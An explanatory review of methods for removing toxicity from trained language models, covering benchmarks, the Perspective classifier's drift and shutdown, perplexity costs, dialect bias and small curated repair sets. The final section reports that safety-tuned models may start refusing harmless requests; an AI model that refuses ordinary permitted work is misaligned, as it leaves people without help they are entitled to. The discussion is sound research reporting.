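# Detoxifying a trained language model with a small repair set: methods, effects and costs

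## How toxicity and utility are measured when a model is repaired

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It writes by drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that developers set by training the model on very large collections of text, mostly from the web. Web text includes insults, slurs and threats, and models that learn from it sometimes produce them, even when given harmless text. Researchers call such output toxic.

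Repairing a model means changing its parameters after training to remove an unwanted behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. The repair set contains the examples used to do this, which are prompts with toxic continuations, clean continuations, or both. Most published tests use base models, which have learned only to predict text, not to follow instructions or refuse requests. Most of these models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The test results may not apply to the much larger models behind commercial assistants.

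A developer who finds that a released model is toxic can repair it, or clean the training text and train a new model. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on cleaned text in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, and each version needed about five days on 128 of Google's TPU cores. In *IRepair*, Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues (2025) repaired models of 0.8 to 1.6 billion parameters by several methods, and the repairs took between 9 minutes and about two hours on a single graphics processor (GPU).

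The other option is to filter the model's output without changing the model. This can lower measured toxicity sharply, but it adds computation to every reply. The filter that Welbl and colleagues tested used up to four candidate texts for each one. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. Li and Wang (2025) also point out in *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair* that filtering leaves the mechanism that generates the toxic text in place.

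### What happens to the weights

Training and repair share the same basic procedure. For a text of T tokens, the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL):

NLL = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next. For each weight, an optimiser computes which direction of change would lower the loss and moves the weight a small step that way. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning means continuing this process on a new, usually much smaller dataset, which in the simplest repair consists of clean text.

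Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices, as the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while a rank-8 LoRA correction adjusts 16,000, split between a 1,000 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 1,000 matrix. This saves memory and computation. Imtiaz and colleagues distinguish LoRA from targeted repair because it does not search for the weights responsible for a particular error.

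Either way, a few thousand examples can damage abilities that have nothing to do with toxicity. Many repairs therefore add a penalty for drifting away from the unrepaired model on ordinary text. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write p for the repaired model's probabilities for the next token and q for the unrepaired model's:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) ), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

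The value is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. Suppose the unrepaired model gives two possible next words a probability of 0.5 each. If the repair shifts them to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.19. The full loss is then

loss = α · NLL(clean continuations) + KL(p ‖ q on ordinary text)

where α sets how hard the repair pushes against the penalty. Imtiaz and colleagues settled on α = 0.5. For ordinary text they had each unrepaired model write about 15,000 passages from an empty prompt, and discarded the roughly 1.2% that a classifier scored as toxic.

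### Prompts and toxicity scores

Most of the literature measures toxicity with *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS*, a benchmark built by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020). They took sentences from a corpus of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored them with a toxicity classifier, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, because a random sample would have contained few toxic sentences. The first half of each sentence, about 12 tokens on average, became the prompt. Of the prompts they kept, 21,744 scored as toxic and 77,272 did not. In the standard test, the model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and the classifier scores each continuation from 0 to 1.

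Repair studies often use only the hardest part of the benchmark, the challenge prompts. Each of these drew a continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more from all five unmodified models in the original study. Published counts of the challenge prompts differ. Gehman and colleagues give 1,225, Imtiaz and colleagues give 1,199 (the usual figure in later work), and Li and Wang give 50, which is also the number of prompts that the IRepair study set aside for tuning. An average over 50 prompts is much noisier than one over 1,199.

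There are three common ways to turn the scores into one number. Average toxicity is the mean score over all continuations. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

The choice of toxicity measure can reverse a ranking. If one model's 25 continuations of a prompt all score 0.3, and another model produces 24 that score 0.05 and one that scores 0.95, the second model has the lower average (about 0.09) but the higher maximum, and only the second counts as a toxic case. Toxicity probability can be high even when few continuations are toxic, because one toxic continuation out of 25 is enough for a prompt to count. Gehman and colleagues found a value of 0.48 for the small GPT-2 model (an early OpenAI system) on non-toxic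 prompts. If every prompt carried the same risk, a rate of 2.6% toxic continuations would produce that figure, since 1 − 0.974²⁵ is about 0.48.

### What the classifiers measure

Nearly all these numbers come from the Perspective API, a free online classifier that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Its makers built it to moderate comment sections and trained it on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found that the instructions to annotators were looser, allowing them to label a comment toxic for rudeness alone.

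Gehman and colleagues read a toxicity score as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw did so on a set in which half the texts were toxic, a mix that no real corpus resembles. If only 2% of a model's outputs are toxic and nothing else differs from the calibration set, Bayes' rule turns a score of 0.9 into a probability of about 16%. Welbl and colleagues also stress that the scores do not measure severity, so a text scored 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one scored 0.5, not more severe.

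The most common open alternative is Detoxify, which Unitary released in 2020. Anyone can download it and keep a fixed version, which avoids one problem with Perspective. However, it is not an independent check on Perspective, because its training data come from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran and so reflect the same idea of toxicity. According to Hartmann and colleagues, its documentation includes a warning that it flags profanity regardless of the author's tone or intent.

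Perspective's scores match human judgement reasonably well on human writing, but less well on machine writing. Three members of the Gehman team labelled 100 web documents and agreed with Perspective on 88% of them, with a correlation of 0.83. On 100 texts from GPT-2, the agreement was 80% and the correlation was 0.65.

Welbl and colleagues collected at least three human ratings for each of 300 continuations per model. On average, the human ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the detoxification was real. But after the strongest interventions, raters judged most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Part of the reason may be that as truly toxic texts become rare, false positives make up a larger share of the high scores. Bias in Perspective also contributes. In the model with the most heavily filtered training text, 30.2% of the continuations scoring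 above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Perspective also rated that model's continuations of tweets in African-American English as more toxic than those of tweets in white-aligned English (toxicity probabilities of 0.22 and 0.14), but the human ratings did not show this gap.

Those experiments filtered training data and steered or filtered outputs; they did not fine-tune a finished model. The warning probably applies to repairs too, because it concerns how the classifier scores output from a model that has become mostly clean. A repair that lowers average toxicity from 0.40 to 0.10 has very likely made a difference readers would notice, but a drop from 0.05 to 0.04 may only reflect a change in how often the model mentions certain groups.

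The protocol also adds errors, because stopping after exactly 20 tokens can cut a harmless word such as "assembly" down to a swearword. Welbl and colleagues found that agreement with human raters tended to rise when they let the continuations run longer.

### Drift, and the closure of Perspective

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective from time to time, often without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the unchanged RealToxicityPrompts texts with Perspective in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (they report 49%). They also rescored continuations from published detoxification methods. For one of these, a 2022 method called UDDIA, expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Rescoring also shifted 24 positions in the toxicity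 ranking of HELM, a public comparison of 37 language models.

When researchers score a repaired model today but copy a rival method's score from an older paper, part of the apparent improvement comes from changes in the classifier. The comparison is sound only if the same version of the classifier scores both sets of texts, so Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their models' continuations and to rescore everyone else's.

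That advice will soon be impossible to follow with Perspective itself. Jigsaw will run the service until 31 December 2026 and will offer no direct help with moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that date, nobody will be able to get a Perspective score for a new text or check an old score. A researcher who rebuilds a repair from 2024 and generates new continuations will be unable to tell whether their toxicity matches the published figure.

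Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, which gives later classifiers a fixed baseline. However, the archive cannot cover the output of future models. The practical solution is to rescore the continuations of both the unrepaired and the repaired model with a fixed version of an open classifier. If the original authors never released their continuations, the old scores cannot be updated.

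Perspective's closure may also do some good, because researchers have often used it both to choose training text and to grade the resulting model. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this hides the classifier's errors, since a model that has learned them scores well. The IRepair study has a mild form of this problem, because it ran the ordinary text for its KL penalty through Perspective and later used Perspective to score the repaired models.

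### Perplexity and its blind spots

A repair study needs to measure utility as well as toxicity, because a model that answers every prompt with a full stop would have a toxicity score near zero. Utility is how well the repaired model still does what it should. For base models, the measure is nearly always perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token on human-written test text.

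Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average is 1.39. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, which is 4, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. If a repair lowers the second probability to 1/8, the average rises to 1.62 and the perplexity to about 5.04. Perplexity is useful for comparing a repaired model with its own unrepaired version rather than with other models, which may split text into different tokens.

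Studies often measure utility on two test sets, WikiText-2 and LAMBADA. The test portion of WikiText-2 contains about 241,000 words from Wikipedia articles and is used to measure how well a model predicts ordinary edited prose. LAMBADA consists of passages whose last word is hard to guess without the wider context, so it tests whether the model still uses information from much earlier in the passage. Imtiaz and colleagues measured a perplexity of 19.44 on WikiText-2 and 30.40 on LAMBADA for the unrepaired GPT-2 Large, which has 812 million parameters.

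Because perplexity is an average, it can hide damage that is limited to a few topics. In Welbl and colleagues' most strongly filtered model, the loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones. Some of the increase on toxic documents is intended, but the loss also rose more on text about women than on text about men, and more on African-American English than on white-aligned English.

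They also give a bound that shows the average is a weak guarantee. If a filter lets every text through with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by at most −(ln ε)/n. For example, a filter that blocks 99% of what a model writes about female actors nearly removes the topic from its output, yet the loss on 100-token passages about them rises by at most 0.046, which is an increase in perplexity of under 5%. The proof concerns filters, but they expect similar problems with fine-tuning.

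Perplexity can also change when readers notice little difference. The same heavily filtered model had a loss about as high as that of an unfiltered model a third of its size, and its accuracy on LAMBADA dropped from 50.1% to 34.9%, yet human raters found its continuations nearly as grammatical and comprehensible as before. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a chat model still answers harmless requests, so repairs to a model that can refuse need a different measure of utility.

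### One repair is a point on a curve

Every repair method has settings, such as the learning rate, the number of training steps and α. Turning them up usually removes more toxicity but also reduces utility more, as Imtiaz and colleagues found when they raised the learning rate. Each method therefore has a curve of toxicity and perplexity scores, with one point for each choice of settings. Method A beats method B if A leaves less toxicity at every perplexity a developer might accept. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much perplexity the developer will accept.

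Published comparisons rarely show the curves of toxicity against perplexity. The IRepair study reports one tuned setting per method, all with the same random seed. GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, started with a toxicity of 40.89 (on a scale of 0 to 100) and a WikiText-2 perplexity of 14.56. Training it on clean text with a KL penalty reduced toxicity to 37.93 and raised perplexity to 16.17. IRepair reduced toxicity to 5.69 and raised perplexity to 16.56. IRepair's result looks far more attractive, but its perplexity is higher, and one point per method doesn't show what toxicity the KL-penalty method would have reached at a perplexity of 16.56.

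The study compares models by dividing toxicity by perplexity and preferring the lower ratio. That cannot be right as a general rule, because making a model's perplexity worse would improve its ratio. Other composite scores, such as Li and Wang's sum of toxicity and two perplexities, correctly worsen when either toxicity or perplexity rises, but they weight the two in a fixed proportion that no developer chose.

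Besides any loss of utility, a repair requires examples and computing time, and these two do not vary together. In the IRepair study, every method used the same repair set of 24,576 pairs of toxic and clean continuations, but GPU time on GPT-2 Large ranged from 733 to 2,032 seconds. Li and Wang halved the repair set but then had to count the time spent choosing which half to keep. The resources needed to produce an example also depend on its source. GPT-2 models generated the 24,576 pairs, so another thousand would have required little more than machine time, but a developer who pays people to write the corrections may care most about the number of examples.

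## 2020 to 2022: Continued training on clean text and its costs

The simplest repair is to continue training a finished model on clean text only. This is usually called domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), after a method that Suchin Gururangan and colleagues published in 2020 for adapting a model to a field by training it further on text from that field. Later that year Gehman and colleagues, including Gururangan, applied the method with non-toxic text as the field. By 2022 other groups had tried it on models more than 4,000 times larger and found that it harms performance on some kinds of text more than on others.

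### GPT-2 and the cleanest 2% of a web corpus

The clean text came from OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training corpus with about 8 million web documents. Gehman and colleagues scored every document for toxicity with Perspective and kept the 2% with the lowest scores. This left 151,915 training documents with an average score of 0.021 and a maximum of 0.032. Only 2.1% of the corpus scored 0.5 or more, so nearly all the text they left out was harmless too. They also excluded the documents that the RealToxicityPrompts sentences came from, to keep test material out of the repair set.

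They then trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for three passes over these documents. The loss was the ordinary negative log-likelihood, with no KL penalty. Later studies often add one and use the result as a baseline. Each update averaged the loss over 512 examples and could change every weight. For comparison, they repeated the training on the most toxic 2% of the corpus. The table shows toxicity probability.

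| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unrepaired | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| DAPT on clean text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| DAPT on toxic text | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Ban on a list of offensive words | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

Expected maximum toxicity fell less steeply, from 0.51 to 0.37 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.75 to 0.57 on toxic ones. Perplexity on held-out text from GPT-2's own corpus rose about 3%, from 18.04 to 18.57.

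The table doesn't show whether DAPT works better than PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal activations while it writes. PPLM scored better, but Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt for it, instead of 25, because each took 14 seconds instead of 0.2. Fewer continuations mean fewer chances to produce something toxic. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, PPLM's 0.17 over 10 continuations would become 0.37 over 25, which is worse than DAPT. Risk varies between prompts, so the true correction is smaller.

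The repaired model could still produce highly toxic text. Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts that led every model they tested, including the detoxified ones, to produce a continuation with a toxicity score of at least 0.9. They asked whether a model might be unable to fully forget toxic training text, either because it has memorised some of it or because toxic examples affect it more than others do.

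Welbl and colleagues removed toxic documents before training, rather than detoxifying the model afterwards. Their most strictly filtered model, trained only on documents with toxicity scores of 0.05 or lower, still produced at least one toxic continuation for 41% of toxic prompts and 17% of non-toxic ones, compared with 87% and 44% for the unfiltered model. Training on documents rated toxic therefore can't be the only cause of toxic continuations. A toxic prompt makes a toxic continuation more likely, a document with a low overall score can contain a rude sentence, and the classifier mistakenly scores some continuations as toxic.

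### Clean text written by the model itself

DAPT needs a large corpus to choose from, and the chosen pages may not resemble what the model tends to write. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, had each model write its own repair set instead. Their best version, which they call SGEAT (augmented), works as follows:

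1. The model writes 100,000 documents of up to 1,000 tokens each, starting from an empty prompt.
2. Perspective scores them, and the researchers keep the cleanest 25,000.
3. They cut each of these in half and use the first half as a prompt, since it has already led to clean text once.
4. The model writes four new continuations of each prompt, which gives 100,000 new texts.
5. They keep the cleaner half, 50,000 texts, and train the model on it for three epochs (passes through the data) with the ordinary NLL.

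Training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on self-generated text lowered its toxicity probability over all prompts from 59% to 37%. DAPT with 150,000 web documents lowered it to 43%. Wang and colleagues count the self-generated text as more data-efficient, since that set had a third as many documents. It also raised perplexity more, from 10.18 to 11.19, compared with 10.40 after DAPT, so neither method was better on both measures. A half-and-half mixture of the two kinds of text fell between them on both.

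Their largest model provides better evidence for training on self-generated text. They plotted its toxicity against perplexity at several stages of training. After one epoch, the model trained on its own text was substantially less toxic than the DAPT model at the same perplexity.

A low toxicity score was not enough to make text useful for repair. When the researchers used only the cleanest prompt to generate a training set, the texts had an average toxicity of 0.0004, but toxicity probability fell only to 52%, presumably because the texts were too alike. When they prompted the model for text that "does not contain rude, disrespectful, and unreasonable languages", it wrote more toxic text than it did with no prompt, and training on the filtered result raised toxicity probability to 62%. Training on comments from a public Jigsaw dataset that human annotators had marked as non-toxic raised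 it to 61%. Those comments had an average Perspective score of 0.17, compared with 0.01 for the DAPT documents, and they read quite unlike the model's original training text.

Wang and colleagues argue that self-generated text works well because it covers what the model is already likely to write. The unrepaired 1.3-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 5.98 on its own clean texts and 7.93 on the clean web pages, so training on its own texts adjusts the probabilities that matter most for its output. The advantage of using a model's own text looks modest, though. When they repaired a 126-million-parameter model with text from the 1.3-billion-parameter one, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.56 to 0.41, nearly as far as with its own text (0.39), and perplexity rose less.

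Later work also suggests that repair text can be shared between models. *UniDetox* (2025) describes a method that distils a detoxifying text from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and applies the same text to three unrelated models of about 7 billion parameters without retuning any settings. It detoxified all three models better than the other methods compared. Undistilled text sampled straight from GPT-2 XL also made the models less toxic. Some of the benefit in the 2022 results may therefore come from training on machine-written text of any kind, and not from the careful selection of clean examples. Wang and colleagues did not report a repair with unfiltered self-generated text, which would have separated the two effects.

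### Larger models take more effort

Wang and colleagues ran both repairs on five base models, all trained on the same corpus. Before repair the models were about equally toxic, which suggests that the amount of toxicity comes from the training text and not from the size of the model. After repair they differed:

| Parameters | Toxicity probability: unrepaired | After DAPT | After self-generated text | Perplexity: unrepaired | After DAPT | After self-generated text |
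|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% | 37% | 30% | 17.76 | 17.97 | 19.55 |
| 357 million | 58% | 43% | 36% | 13.18 | 13.33 | 14.39 |
| 1.3 billion | 59% | 43% | 37% | 10.18 | 10.40 | 11.19 |
| 8.3 billion | 59% | 45% | 38% | 7.86 | 8.12 | 8.91 |
| 530 billion | 59% | 49% | 43% | 6.27 | 7.32 | 7.86 |

Training on self-generated text lowered toxicity probability by 27 percentage points in the smallest model and 16 in the largest. This trend toward smaller reductions in larger models depends heavily on those two models. The reductions were nearly the same (22, 22 and 21 points) in the three models between them, although their sizes spanned a 23-fold range, from 357 million to 8.3 billion parameters.

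The largest model also had half the learning rate of the others, which could account for some of the extra toxicity it kept. A lower learning rate should have better preserved its general ability to predict text, but DAPT raised perplexity by 17% in this 530-billion-parameter model, compared with about 1% in the smallest.

Training the largest model for five epochs instead of three on the same self-generated texts lowered its toxicity probability from 43% to 39%, but raised perplexity from 7.86 to 9.63 and reduced average accuracy on nine question-answering and language-understanding tasks from 62.6% to 58.8% (the unrepaired model scored 64.6%). Doubling the number of texts to 100,000 and keeping to three epochs brought toxicity probability to 41%, with a perplexity of 7.92 and an accuracy of 62.0%. At this model size, adding new texts did much less harm to perplexity and accuracy for each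 point of toxicity removed than repeating the same ones.

All five models in the table are base models, and only one has more than 10 billion parameters, so they provide only weak evidence about the large chat models in use today.

### Adapter layers

Wang and colleagues also asked whether a repair needs to change the original weights at all. An adapter is a pair of small matrices that researchers insert into each layer of the model. One matrix compresses the layer's activations into a shorter list of numbers, the other expands them, and the adapter adds the result to the original activations. Training changes only the adapters, which start close to zero and so have almost no effect at first. In the 530-billion-parameter model, each activation is a list of 20,480 numbers, which the adapter compresses to 1,024. Such a pair has about 42 million weights, a tenth as many as a single 20,480 by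 20,480 matrix.

For the two largest models, they trained the adapters until toxicity was about as low as after whole-model training, then compared the other measures. Matching toxicity this way makes the comparison much easier to interpret than most in this literature. In each cell below, whole-model training comes before the slash and adapters after it.

| Model and repair text | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Task accuracy |
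|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 billion, web text | 45% / 45% | 8.12 / 7.99 | 59.1% / 59.4% |
| 8.3 billion, self-generated | 38% / 38% | 8.91 / 8.88 | 59.1% / 59.0% |
| 530 billion, web text | 49% / 49% | 7.32 / 6.69 | 63.4% / 63.7% |
| 530 billion, self-generated | 43% / 41% | 7.86 / 7.22 | 62.6% / 63.3% |

The gain from adapters is clear only at 530 billion parameters, where they cut the rise in perplexity from 1.05 to 0.42 with web text and from 1.59 to 0.95 with self-generated text. At 8.3 billion, the differences are small. At 1.3 billion, adapters had no advantage, since their best setting matched the perplexity of whole-model training but left toxicity probability 2 points higher. Prefix tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a set of vectors to place before its input, did worse than adapters at 1.3 billion. For the model sizes in most repair studies, these results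 give little reason to expect adapters to reduce the damage to the model, although they save memory.

### Unequal costs

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) showed in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that detoxification does not raise perplexity evenly, so an average increase of a few percent can hide larger increases on some text. They detoxified GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) in four ways. One was DAPT, using non-toxic online comments instead of web pages. The other three did not change the model's weights: PPLM; GeDi, which steers each word choice with a smaller second model; and a filter that picks the least toxic of 10 outputs.

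They used tweets in African-American English as test texts, along with versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, which is closer to most web text. The two versions of each tweet differed only in dialect. The researchers also added 1,000 tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim", and used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from both sets.

Perplexity rose on all the harmless tweets, but most on those in African-American English and those mentioning minority identities. With PPLM, it grew by a factor of 2.1 on white-aligned English and 4.3 on the identity tweets. Stronger settings widened the gap. The unrepaired model's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English, and at GeDi's strongest tested setting it was almost 400 times as high. PPLM and GeDi steer the model's output instead of retraining it, so the factor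 of 400 is not an estimate for DAPT. Xu and colleagues report that DAPT shows the same pattern and that longer training makes it worse, but they give the size of the effect only in a chart.

They also had crowdworkers compare the detoxified models' continuations with those of the unrepaired GPT-2, on 50 prompts in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the workers rated every method except DAPT as less fluent than the unrepaired model. Every method did worse on prompts in African-American English, especially at staying on topic.

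The likely cause is the labelled data. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English tend to mistake it for rudeness, and many truly toxic comments attack minorities, so text labelled toxic names those groups disproportionately often. A clean corpus chosen with such labels, or with a classifier trained on them, contains too little of the dialect and too few mentions of the groups, so training on it lowers the probability the model assigns to both. Some of the perplexity increase arises because Xu and colleagues trained on comments and tested on tweets, but that doesn't obviously explain a gap between two versions of the same tweet.

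Wang and colleagues looked for the same problem in their 1.3-billion-parameter model after training on self-generated text, and found much less of it. Perplexity rose by 9% on Wikipedia sentences about both male and female actors, and by 9% to 10% on those about the four ethnic groups they compared. The increase was largest for Hispanic Americans, which they attributed to the unrepaired model's already high perplexity on those sentences. Welbl and colleagues' results count against that explanation. Their unfiltered model predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about any other group, yet filtering worsened those predictions most. Wikipedia sentences are also edited standard English, so the milder result doesn't show how the training affects dialect, where Xu and colleagues found some of the worst damage.

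### Human ratings fall less than the scores

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Welbl and colleagues combined filtered training text, an output filter and PPLM, and reduced toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts to 0.01, a seventeenth of the lowest figure in the Gehman study. They questioned whether reductions at this level mattered to readers, because many of the remaining high scores were false positives.

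That experiment did not include DAPT, but Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on their repairs. For each of 300 prompts, five crowdworkers judged the continuation that Perspective had scored as most toxic out of 25. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, training on self-generated text lowered the average Perspective score from 0.57 to 0.43 (25%) and the human score from 0.44 to 0.36 (18%). For the largest model, the reductions were 19% and 10%. Across 19 models, the two kinds of score gave closely matching rankings (a correlation of 0.97), so Perspective was a good guide to which model was cleaner, but it overstated how much the repairs had helped. It also made large errors on individual texts. The document with the highest toxicity score they found in the pretraining corpus, 0.993, was an advertisement for a domestic cleaning company in Hertfordshire.

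### Why clean text is a blunt instrument

Much of this follows from the loss. At each position in a clean text, the model gives every possible next token a raw score and converts these scores into probabilities. Training on the NLL changes the raw scores in proportion to the following amounts:

- for the token that comes next in the text: 1 − p(token)
- for every other token: −p(token)

Suppose the text reads "He is a complete stranger", and before the last word the model gives "stranger" a probability of 0.5 and "gentleman" and "idiot" 0.25 each. If one update raises the raw score of "stranger" by 0.5 and lowers the other two by 0.25 each, the probability of "stranger" rises to about 0.68, while "gentleman" and "idiot" fall to about 0.16 each. The loss treats the insult and the compliment alike because neither was the next word. Toxic words become rarer only because they almost never appear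 in the clean corpus, and harmless words missing from the corpus become rarer too.

Perplexity rose almost as much on clean text as on text overall, which fits this account, because a repair that removed toxicity and little else should raise perplexity mainly on toxic text. In Gehman and colleagues' experiment, it rose by 2.9% on the full test set and 2.7% on the non-toxic part. When the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on self-generated text, its perplexity rose by 9.9% on the full test set and 9.8% on the cleanest tenth. GPT-2's perplexity also rose about as much when Gehman and colleagues trained it on toxic documents (to 18.53) as when they used clean ones (to 18.57), so the increase seems to come from training on any narrow slice of the web.

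Clean documents also contain few of the situations in which a model turns toxic. Training on them doesn't directly teach the model to continue an insult politely, so any improvement there must carry over from other contexts. Training on self-generated text lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's toxicity probability from 51% to 26% on non-toxic prompts, but only from 90% to 77% on toxic ones. If all prompts of each kind carried the same risk, the share of individual continuations that were toxic would have fallen by 57% on non-toxic prompts and by 35% on toxic ones.

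Training the whole model spreads these changes across every weight, including those behind unrelated abilities. In the 530-billion-parameter model, DAPT lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests the use of distant context, from 76.9% to 70.7%. The average over nine tasks mostly hides this loss. Adapters keep the original weights fixed, but they are added to every layer, and the method does not identify which layers produce the toxic text.

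Gehman and colleagues had a toxic corpus as large as their clean one, but in their DAPT experiments they used it only to show that the method can make a model more toxic or less toxic. The corpus could not help DAPT remove toxicity, because training on a toxic document with the plain NLL makes that document more probable. Gehman and colleagues suggested that hand-picked toxic documents might serve as negative examples for methods that steer a model's output rather than retrain it.

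## 2021 to 2026: Small curated sets and the problem of over-refusal

A developer can write a small set of examples for the situations in which a model produces toxic text, instead of collecting the large clean corpus that DAPT requires. Researchers have used as few as 80 written examples to change how models answer questions, and only one in models that had already learned to refuse. Small sets often have little effect on general ability, but a model trained on them may start to refuse harmless requests.

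### Eighty written answers

Solaiman and Dennison (2021) tested a set of this size at OpenAI in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They chose eight sensitive categories, including health, abuse and terrorism, and wrote the position a model should take on each. On appearance, for example, it should treat beauty as subjective. They then wrote 80 questions, of which 70 covered broad topics such as history, science and government policy, and 10 targeted categories in which the model had done badly, with questions such as "What makes a person beautiful?"

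A professional writer answered each question in 40 to 340 words. For the 10 targeted questions, the writer followed an outline of the desired answer. Solaiman and Dennison checked the other 70 answers and changed them where necessary. They had first tried texts that one of them wrote, but the model's answers were no better than those texts. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) reports that the finished set took up about 120 kilobytes, compared with 570 gigabytes of training text for GPT-3.

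They fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same 80 texts. The largest model received only 40 updates, from two passes in batches of four, at a low learning rate. To decide how many texts they needed, they had trained that model on increasing numbers of examples and tracked its punctuation, answer length and whether it answered the question. All three mostly levelled off at about 60 examples. None of them measures toxicity, so 60 is roughly how many examples the model needed to learn the format, not a known minimum for detoxification.

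The test had 40 new questions, 34 of which had no close match in the training set. Each model answered every question three times. Perspective scored the answers, and three people rated how well each fitted the chosen positions, from 1 to 5. For the largest model, the average rating rose from 3.20 to 4.56 on health and from 2.86 to 3.93 on abuse, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism.

The effect grew with model size. The largest model had the highest average toxicity before the repair and the lowest after it. But in the 2022 experiments with self-generated text, the largest model lost the least toxicity. The tests differ too much to show which trend is general. GPT-3's toxicity rose with size before the repair, so there was more to remove from the larger models, and the PALMS prompts were questions instead of half-finished sentences. Solaiman and Dennison also suggest that larger models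 should need fewer examples, but they gave every model the same 80.

As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. This reduced toxicity, but less than the 80 answers did, so clean prose accounts for part of the improvement. But the passages weren't in question-and-answer form. A base model may treat a question as the opening of a forum thread and continue with a rant, as the largest GPT-3 did when asked why sex requires consent. Training it to answer in the style of an encyclopaedia would prevent much of that, whatever positions the answers took.

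General ability hardly changed. The largest model lost about 0.35 points on average across 18 tests of arithmetic, word puzzles and language understanding, and its biggest drop was 2.1 points, on six-digit addition. Accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 84.25% to 83.5%, a much smaller loss than DAPT caused in the 530-billion-parameter model.

The repair was less reliable outside the question-and-answer format. Solaiman and Dennison also had the models complete phrases about social groups and counted the descriptive words. The most common word for Muslims changed from "brotherhood" to "heterosexual" in the largest model and from "brotherhood" to "terrorism" in the smallest.

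### Refusals mixed into instruction data

Each text in the PALMS dataset answers a question. Most later safety datasets instead teach the model to refuse harmful requests, because a model that follows instructions can do harm that toxicity scores don't measure, such as politely explaining how to break into a house. Researchers therefore also measure how often a model complies with such requests.

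Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) studied how many refusals a model needs in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They used LoRA to teach three base models with 7 or 13 billion parameters to follow instructions, training them on 20,000 examples from the public Alpaca dataset plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. The harmful requests in the safety examples came from an Anthropic dataset of attempts to provoke a model. GPT-3.5 rewrote these requests as instructions and wrote safe responses, most of them refusals, which the researchers reviewed by hand. The models learned to follow instructions and to refuse at the same time, so this is not quite a repair of a finished assistant.

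With no safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness, as scored by a classifier trained on human ratings of harm, started to fall with the first 100 safety examples. It had fallen substantially by 500 to 1,000 examples, or about 2% to 5% of the training data.

However, the classifier was biased towards refusals. It was trained only on attempts to provoke harm, and it often scored helpful responses to ordinary requests as harmful. Bianchi and colleagues trained a second version with 2,000 helpful responses labelled harmless added to the data, and found the same pattern.

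The wording of the examples mattered as well as their number. Models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained to refuse such instructions.

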